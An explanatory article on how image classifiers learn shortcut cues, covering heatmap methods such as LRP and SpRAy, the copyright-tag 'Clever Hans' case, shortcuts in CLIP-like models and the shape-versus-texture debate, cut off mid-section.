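# Finding out what an image classifier has learned: shortcut cues, failures on unusual inputs, and debugging training

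## How an image classifier can be right for the wrong reason

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "red light". To build one, engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled. An automatic procedure, called training, then adjusts the values in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of them, until its answers match those labels. Engineers do not write the rules the network uses to choose a label. They then measure the percentage of pictures kept out of training that the network labels correctly. This percentage, called test accuracy, is the usual figure for comparing classifiers.

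High test accuracy does not show how a classifier chose its labels. A cue is any property of an image that a classifier can use to choose a label, such as an animal's outline, the texture of its coat, the field behind it, or even a copyright tag in the corner of a horse photograph. If two cues always occur together in the test images, the test results cannot show which one the classifier used. The difference shows up later, on images that contain one cue without the other.

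### What happens during training

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose basic part is the filter. A filter is a small grid of numbers (weights), say three by three, that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the results. Suppose the left column of weights is −1, the middle column 0 and the right column +1. The sum is zero over an even patch of sky and 3 over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, so this filter responds to vertical edges.

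The grid of sums from all positions is the filter's feature map. A layer is a set of filters that work on the same input. The next layer takes their feature maps as its input, which lets it respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A unit is one internal component whose activity an engineer can record, such as a neuron or a channel (the output of one filter). The last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the activity of the units before it, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and pass information between them, but they also consist of layers and units.

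For each labelled image, the training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers choose only the settings, called hyperparameters, such as the filter size and the learning rate, which controls how large the shifts are.

Any cue that goes with the label will lower the loss, whether or not it is part of the cow, and an easy cue will lower it soon. After that, the pressure to learn anything else drops. With the logarithmic loss, each image's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. When the network is guessing between two labels, *p* is 0.5. Once the green of a meadow has brought *p* to 0.99, the effect is fifty times weaker, although the network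 may have learned almost nothing about the animal's outline. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this sequence and adds a last step, in which the model memorises the few training images where the easy cue gives the wrong answer. Training accuracy can therefore be perfect even on those images.

### Shortcuts and core cues

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the standard account of the problem, defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The word is also used for the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with the class, so it fails elsewhere. A core cue, such as the shape of a cow, does have a lasting connection with the class.

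Their definition is based on nested sets of the rules a network could implement. Only some of these rules fit the training images. Fewer also work on new images from the same source, because a network can fit its training images by memorising them. Fewer still, including the rule people intended, also work when the images change in some systematic way. Shortcuts are the rules that work on new images from the same source but fail after such a change.

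A toy experiment makes the point. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image the stars stood at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement and fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned where the object was and not what shape it had. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and position all fitted the training data, and no test on similar images could have separated them. (A convolutional network would not have taken this particular shortcut, since a filter responds in the same way wherever it lands. The design of a network removes some shortcuts and leaves others open.)

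Engineers usually make a test set by shuffling all their pictures and setting some aside, so any peculiarity of the collection ends up in both the training and test sets. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object that data do not come shuffled in nature, and that shuffling destroys information about how the data vary from one source to another. That information would show whether a cue is stable.

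Calling a cue a shortcut involves a judgement about the task. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, and people can disagree about what to expect. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that vision researchers commonly assume the foreground is relevant and the background is not. That assumption may be wrong for a camera that will only watch one meadow.

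### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a well-known thought experiment about cows and camels. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cow and camel pictures, with grass in 95% of the cow pictures and sand in 95% of the camel pictures (the percentages here are invented). A rule could ignore the animal and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The table shows the make-up of three test sets of 1,000 pictures each and how the rule does on them.

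| | Same source as training | Background carries no information | Background always misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 | 0 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 | 500 |
| Right answers | 950 | 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% | 0% |

The rule is right exactly when the background suggests the animal in the picture, so its accuracy equals the share of pictures in which background and label agree. The 95% measures how often they agree in these photographs, not how well the rule recognises cows.

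Real classifiers mostly use several cues at once. If *a* is the share of pictures in which background and animal agree, *A* the accuracy on those pictures and *C* the accuracy on the rest, then the test score is *aA* + (1 − *a*)*C*. With *a* at 0.95 and *A* at 100%, raising *C* from 0 to 100% raises the score by only five points, from 95% for a classifier that only uses the background to 100% for a perfect one. A classifier that used the animal's outline and got 94% right on any background would score lower on the ordinary test than the one that only uses the background, so an engineer who chose by test score would choose the wrong classifier.

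Image classifiers can fail to recognise cows away from grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. Its first label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "beach" and no cow. The reverse error also happens. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that researchers have seen models label an empty green pasture "ox". (ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have long trained and compared classifiers.) *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes classifiers that label a bird feeder "hummingbird" when there is no bird in the picture, and notes that this does not necessarily hurt test performance.

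For a measured counterpart to the table there is an experiment by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They trained a small convolutional network to name four shapes, each of which usually came with its own texture. It scored 89.4% when shape and texture went together as in training and 5.6% when they conflicted. Guessing would have given 25%. A score so far below guessing means that the network was following something else, and on 87.9% of the conflicting images it did give the label that belonged to the texture. (Whether networks trained on ordinary photographs favour texture over shape is a longer dispute.)

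A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one using camera traps, which are cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of pictures taken at those places on other days, and 41.04% of pictures from nine new places in the same region. Scenery may not explain all of this. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, but the rate at new places (19.56%) was still more than double that at familiar ones (8.14%).

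When engineers know which cue to suspect, they can replace the single average with a separate accuracy for each combination of class and cue, such as "cow on sand". The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy. For the background rule, it is 0% on the same ordinary test set where the rule scored 95% overall. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports this measure for a network that sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour, blond or dark, with gender as the suspect cue. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The network averaged 94.8% on the test set but scored 41.1% on its worst group, although its worst-group accuracy on the training images was 99.9%. The measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but someone must first identify the cue and label the images for it.

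### What a model represents and what it relies on

A network that does poorly on cows on sand may still have learned what a cow looks like, because a model can represent a cue without relying on it. A model represents a cue if someone can read the cue from its internal activity, and it relies on the cue to the degree that its output changes when someone removes or alters the cue.

A network could have two units before its last layer: *g*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and *s*, which is +1 for the outline of a cow and −1 for that of a camel. Suppose the last layer computes 3*g* + *s* and answers "cow" if the result is positive and "camel" if it is negative. A cow on sand gets −3 + 1 = −2, so the network answers "camel". Although *s* represents the outline perfectly, changing the outline never changes the answer as long as the picture contains grass or sand. If the last layer computed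 *g* + 3*s* instead, the same two units would give the right answer every time.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a coat or a dress below. The garment was the intended cue, but in training the digit always matched it. When the two later disagreed, the network classified by the digit, and its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and garment was 0%. They then fitted a simple classifier to the activity of the network's final convolutional layer, using images in which digit and garment were not linked. The new classifier recognised the garments with high accuracy, even for the worst-performing combination, so the layer did contain information about the garment. This information was harder to recover when the garments were replaced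 with cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, and the digit still matched every time in training.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that information can be read accurately from a late layer even if it has no function there, so finding a unit that responds to grass does not prove that the classifier's answer depends on grass.

For reliance there is a formula in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about choosing algorithms and not about images. Let *h* be the output of the model, *y* the right answer, and *h̄* the output averaged over the values of the cue while the core information stays the same. If the cue has lost its relation to *y*, then

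E[(*h* − *y*)²] = E[(*h̄* − *y*)²] + E[(*h* − *h̄*)²],

where E stands for the average over all cases. The last term is the variation in the output that the cue causes, and the model relies on the cue if this term is above zero. Write +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and take the background rule to the middle column of the table. It is off by 2 on half the pictures, so the average squared error is 2. Averaged over backgrounds its output is 0, which is off by 1 every time. The other 1 is the price of relying on the background.

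### Three ways of finding out

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut cue is to change the cue and see whether the answer changes. In photos of cows on grass, for example, an engineer can paste the cow onto sand or paint the grass grey, then count how many answers change. This count supplements the test score by measuring how much the classifier relies on the grass, but the method only covers cues that somebody thought of changing.

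A heatmap is a picture that marks how much each region of an input contributed to the output, according to some attribution method. An engineer can check whether the marked region is the animal or the field. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) shows a heatmap for a small dog that a classifier had labelled "big dog", and interprets it as a sign that the model associates outdoor backgrounds with big dogs. A heatmap could reveal a possible shortcut that nobody had considered, and it needs no new test pictures. But it marks only locations, so it can't show whether the classifier relied on a cow's colour, texture or outline, which all occupy the same place.

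Engineers can also examine a classifier's internal units by collecting the images that make a unit most active, guessing what it responds to, and switching it off to see whether the answers change. This could warn them about pictures that are not in any test set yet and show them where to intervene. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes an internal component that responded to graffiti and contributed to the label "freight car". Switching it off made the model less dependent on graffiti, with little loss of overall accuracy.

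## Horse photographs recognised by a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The task is to decide which of twenty kinds of object, such as horses, boats or aeroplanes, a picture contains. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a small copyright tag near the bottom edge, often in the left corner. The competition's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for many years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019).

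In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues showed that one successful classifier used a copyright tag to recognise horses. They named this kind of fault after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans got about nine in ten answers right by watching how the questioner reacted.

The study compared two classifiers. The older design, a Fisher-vector classifier, records the directions of edges in many small patches of a picture, condenses them into a long list of numbers (the Fisher vector), and computes a score for "horse" as a weighted sum of that list. It is not a neural network. The other was a deep convolutional network, trained first to sort ImageNet photographs and then further on PASCAL pictures.

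The usual measure for this collection is average precision, which is 100% when every picture with a horse gets a higher horse score than every picture without one. The older Fisher-vector classifier nearly matched the network on horses, scoring 80.45% against 81.60%. Averaged over all twenty classes, it trailed by about 12 percentage points, with 59.99% against 72.12%.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

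Lapuschkin and colleagues made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score for a label among the pixels of the picture. The calculation runs backwards through the network. It starts with the score, which counts as the relevance of the output, and splits this amount among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It then splits each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. In symbols,

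*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *R*ⱼ is the relevance of unit *j* and *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to it. In the simplest version, *z*ᵢⱼ is the activity of unit *i* times the weight that connects it to unit *j*. The shares at each unit add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score. This is the conservation rule.

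Suppose a network has two inputs, *t* for a tag and *h* for a horse, with *t* = 1 and *h* = 2. One hidden unit computes 3*t* + 0.5*h* = 4 and another computes *t* + 0.5*h* = 2. The horse score is the first unit plus twice the second, or 4 + 4 = 8.

1. Each hidden unit contributed 4 to the score, so each gets a relevance of 4.
2. In the first unit, 3 of the 4 came from the tag and 1 from the horse. The tag gets 3 and the horse 1.
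3. In the second unit, tag and horse contributed equally, so each gets 2.
4. The tag ends up with 3 + 2 = 5 and the horse with 1 + 2 = 3. Together they make 8, the score.

LRP's conservation rule does not guarantee that removing an input would lower the score by that input's share. Suppose a unit with inputs *t* and *h* outputs *t* + *h* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and LRP gives each input 0.5, but removing either one lowers the output to 0. So a heatmap can suggest which cue to test, but measuring the cue's effect requires removing it and running the classifier again.

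When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes the shares enormous. One of LRP's several variants therefore adds a small number to the denominator, which makes the total slightly inexact. In the Fisher-vector classifier, relevance can only be traced back to patches, so Lapuschkin and colleagues spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. This makes the classifier's heatmaps coarser than the network's.

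### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

On some horse pictures, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's mostly marked the corner with the copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, but the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled the picture a horse.

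These edits show directly that the Fisher-vector classifier relies on the tag, but only in individual pictures. To test the class as a whole, the team compared horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures. The network did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the tagged pictures were not simply easier.

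This kind of comparison can also mislead. Both classifiers seemed to do better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles. The Fisher-vector heatmaps marked the hurdles, but the network's heatmaps marked the rider's knees and the horse itself, photographed from the front in mid-jump. Hurdles and this pose tend to occur together, so the recognition rates could not show which had helped the network.

The older classifier used another shortcut for boats, recognising them largely by the water in the lower half of the picture. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the network did better, though they did not test them separately. The Fisher-vector classifier describes eight areas of each picture separately, so training can give a large weight to a pattern in one place, such as the bottom left. The network had already learned from a much larger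 and more varied collection, with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse).

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

Finding the tag this way requires somebody to look at the right heatmap, and checking thousands of them is tedious. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few from each group.

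1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, here 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Write the links as a matrix *W*, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise, and form the Laplacian *L* = *D* − *W*. The matrix *D* has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of *L*, put them in ascending order and look for a large jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
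6. Inspect the clusters, especially the small or isolated ones.

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number λ for which some list of values *v*, not all zero, satisfies *Lv* = λ*v*. The list has one value for each heatmap, and *L* multiplies that value by the heatmap's number of links, then subtracts the values of the heatmaps linked to it. If a group of heatmaps has no links to the rest, giving its members the value 1 and all other heatmaps the value 0 makes every result 0. Each separate group therefore adds one eigenvalue of 0, so the eigenvalues can be used to count clusters.

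Suppose there are five heatmaps, three that mark the horse and two that mark the tag, with links between all those that mark the same thing. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. Real groups are rarely so separate. With one stray link between the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17, and the largest jump still comes after the second. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.)

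The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs fell into four clusters. Heatmaps in one cluster marked the horse and rider, and those in another marked hurdles and other surroundings of riding. The other two clusters both marked the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The network's heatmaps formed a single main cluster. The photographs also formed a single main cluster when the team ran the same procedure on them, so sorting the pictures without the heatmaps would not have exposed the tag.

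The team already knew about the tag from looking at single heatmaps, but SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network needed square inputs, so the team had filled the space around each picture by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, and one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps marked those bands. The team had missed this when they looked through heatmaps from all twenty classes. A mark along the border of a single heatmap is easy to dismiss as noise when the aeroplane is marked as well, but many heatmaps with the same mark in the same place form a cluster.

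Lapuschkin and colleagues again tested the cue by changing it. Of the fillings they tried for the bands, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, and sky blue lowered it much less. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score of pictures without an aeroplane. The network did not mainly depend on the bands, but they warn that it might raise many false alarms on camera images of an empty sky.

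SpRAy probably works best for cues that stay in one place. The tag formed two clusters because its position differed between upright and wide pictures. A cue that can appear anywhere, such as a patch of grass, might not form a cluster. A person must also work out what the heatmaps in a cluster have in common. Whether people generally notice a cue they did not expect is a separate question.

### The same fault in models trained without labels

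The network probably avoided the tag because of its earlier training on ImageNet. Many engineers now rely even more heavily on earlier training. They take someone else's large model, leave it unchanged, and train only a simple classifier on its representation. These large models often learn without class labels, and any shortcut in them can pass to every classifier built on them. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, calls such models "a single point of failure".

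The article describes work by the institute's researchers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, examines four such models. CLIP learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops.

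These models produce no label scores for LRP to divide among pixels, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between pictures instead. The model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides each number among the pixels of its picture and multiplies the results. This gives each pair of regions, one from each picture, a score for how much it contributed to the similarity.

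PubMedCLIP represented two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had writing on them. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. When the pictures showed people holding fish, all the models trained without labels responded to the people, and CLIP responded especially to faces. Kauffmann and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on these representations and tested them on pictures where the cue no longer helped. The table also includes an ordinary network trained with labels for comparison.

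| Model | Task | Cue | Ordinary test | Cue no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 in X-rays | writing | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 8 kinds of truck | logo | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 8 kinds of truck | logo | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels | 8 kinds of truck | logo | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | 16 kinds of fish | people | 86.5% | 83.8% |
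| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 16 kinds of fish | people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 16 kinds of fish | people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is the most convincing, because Kauffmann and colleagues changed the cue by adding the logo to every test picture. After that, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks of other kinds that it labelled "garbage truck", against less than 15% for the other models. Removing the five feature maps in an early layer that responded most to text brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back to 85.0%, without lowering it on the ordinary test. When they removed twenty, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both tests.

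The fish test used only pictures with people in them, with the classes reweighted so that a person no longer hinted at the kind of fish. The network trained with labels lost two points, so harder pictures may explain part of Barlow Twins' loss of 7.5 points. But in more than 70% of its errors, Barlow Twins predicted one of the six kinds of fish that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

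The X-ray result has the largest loss and the weakest evidence. All the COVID-19 cases came from a mixed collection on GitHub, and most of the other X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier raised no false alarms on the NIH X-rays, but it did on 40% of the GitHub X-rays without COVID-19. The test set had only 25 of those, so 40% is ten X-rays. The two sources may also differ in more than the writing on the images.

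Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the fault more to how these models learn than to the data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match it with a caption, and a person in the middle of a picture will appear in most crops of it, which is enough for SimCLR and Barlow Twins to match the crops. If this explanation is right, collecting more pictures of the same sort would not remove the fault.

They say their findings are the first of this kind for models trained without labels, but two earlier papers had reported similar faults in anomaly detectors, which learn what normal pictures look like and flag the rest. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found that some of these detectors respond to watermarks. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared heatmaps with defects that people had outlined on photographs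 of factory products. One detector scored 96.4 out of 100 at telling defective toothbrushes from good ones, but its heatmaps scored only about 20 out of 100 for matching the outlined defects.

The 2024 preprint adds a case in which improving the pictures made a defect detector perform worse. D2Neighbors, a simple detector, compares each product photograph, pixel by pixel, with the most similar photographs of flawless products. Its heatmaps marked the defects but also fine grain all over the picture. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues then shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths the grain away. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more elaborate detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the team kept the new shrinking method but slightly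 blurred all the pictures, in both training and use, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96.

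## Shape, texture or colour: what ImageNet classifiers rely on

The shape of a cat and the texture of its fur occupy the same pixels, so nobody can cut one out and paste it into another photograph, as Lapuschkin and colleagues could with a copyright tag. Researchers have still tried to measure which of the two a network uses after training on ImageNet. A team in 2018 concluded that it was texture, a team in 2025 said local shape, and a team in 2026 said texture again. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what their tests measure.

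Texture here means a pattern that repeats over a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Global shape is the overall form of an object, and local shape is the form of its parts, such as an ear or a wheel.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, as researchers used to assume. It used cue-conflict images, in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another. When shown an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

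They made the images by style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two pictures.

1. Run a photograph of an object through the network and record the feature maps of a deep layer. These preserve the layout of the object.
2. Run a photograph of a texture through the network. For each pair of feature maps *i* and *j*, multiply their activities at every position *p* and add up the products: *G*ᵢⱼ = Σₚ *F*ᵢₚ*F*ⱼₚ. These sums record which patterns occur together but not where, since shuffling the positions would leave them unchanged.
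3. Adjust the pixels of a third picture until its feature maps resemble those of the object and its sums resemble those of the texture.

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. For objects with no texture of their own, such as bottles, they used a picture of many side by side. They only used photographs that all four networks in the study recognised. They combined these into 1,280 images, each with the shape of one photograph and the texture of another, and left out the 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same category.

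Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ),

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture. It ignores answers that match neither. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

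Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The networks did much worse on these than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because these kinds of images were unfamiliar. The team put more weight on cue-conflict images because they look more like photographs.

### Training without useful textures

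Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture came from the network's design or from its training pictures. They converted every ImageNet picture to the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that its texture no longer carried information about the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the convolutional design does not force a network to rely on texture.

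They checked the repainting with networks that can only use small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on repainted pictures, this dropped to 10.0%. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

The team also measured how the repainted pictures affected performance on ordinary tasks. Corruption error, where lower is better, is a relative error rate averaged over 15 kinds of image damage, such as noise, fog and heavy compression.

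| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues credit the shift towards shape for the improvements, but the table provides limited support for this explanation. The network trained only on repainted pictures was 16 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the ordinary network, and its corruption error was slightly worse. However, it withstood most of the distortions in a separate test, such as added noise and low contrast. The network trained on both kinds of pictures had the best corruption error, but the greater variety of its training pictures could explain that even if shape played no part.

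### What the conflict images leave open

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict images. One is that the textures also contain colours and pieces of contour, so a boat in "chair texture" has recognisable bits of chair in it. Style transfer makes this likely, because the sums in step 2 include feature maps that respond to colours and short contours.

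Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape covers only part of it. A network that adds up evidence from every position so receives more evidence for the texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did, which supports their objection. Geirhos and colleagues had already seen a hint of this effect. The networks' texture bias was weaker when the images were silhouettes filled with texture on a white background, although they considered those images harder to interpret.

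The remaining objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. This probably does not explain most of the gap between people and classifiers. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten people to ignore the shapes and choose by texture, but their answers still leaned substantially towards shape.

People may have chosen shape over texture simply because they had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name shapes and textures from the cue-conflict collection. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

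Kim and colleagues also criticise the score itself. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can therefore rise while a network gets worse. When they stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, from 32 down to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell and shape bias rose.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels are permitted. Kim and colleagues tested a range of convolutional networks on conflict images. With all ImageNet labels permitted, the top answer matched the shape in an average of 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With only a preselected set of labels permitted, the averages were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias (shape matches as a share of all shape and texture matches) is 16% with all labels and 40% with the preselected set.

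Their replacement test presents shape and texture each as purely as they could manage, and accounts for how high the right label ranks among all the labels. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older images, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new test uses ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, so the result partly depends on how hard those categories are.

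### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict altogether. They took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time, and measured how much accuracy was left.

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are only about 37 pixels wide, so that heads and wheels come apart as well.
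- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. It smooths fur but keeps strong edges.
- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The test used 800 pictures from the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 recognised with high confidence. Twenty people took part, seeing each picture in only one version and choosing from written names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy kept by each network and by the people as a group.

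| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional network) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
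| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the local shapes were disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape and has no built-in bias towards texture. Disrupting the global shape reduced accuracy slightly less than smoothing the texture did, so the results do not support the older view that networks recognise whole outlines. Both teams found that the network depends on small-scale information, but they disagree about whether to call it texture or local shape.

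The newer training recipe raised the figure for local shape from 28% to 62% without changing the network's design. It trains the network for longer and alters the training pictures more heavily, for example by blanking out random rectangles. Burgert and colleagues warn that such alterations resemble the shuffling, so they may have partly prepared the network for the test. Newer training does not always raise the figure, which is only 24% for EfficientNet.

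Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team drew only these edges onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 54% on pictures with the added edges and 7% on shuffled ones, so the edges could account for about half of its loss. For ConvNeXtV2, the scores were 91% and 35%, so the edges mattered much less.

Disrupting local shape also did more damage than smoothing texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions include zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls. On average, the network kept only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 80% in the 16-category test, which had easier pictures and broader labels. A network may be able to recognise a dog without the texture of its coat but need that texture to tell two breeds apart.

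### Colour in medical images and texture in aerial ones

The suppression test also works on pictures for which cue-conflict versions make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five datasets of medical images and five of aerial and satellite images, and compared them with networks that classify everyday photographs.

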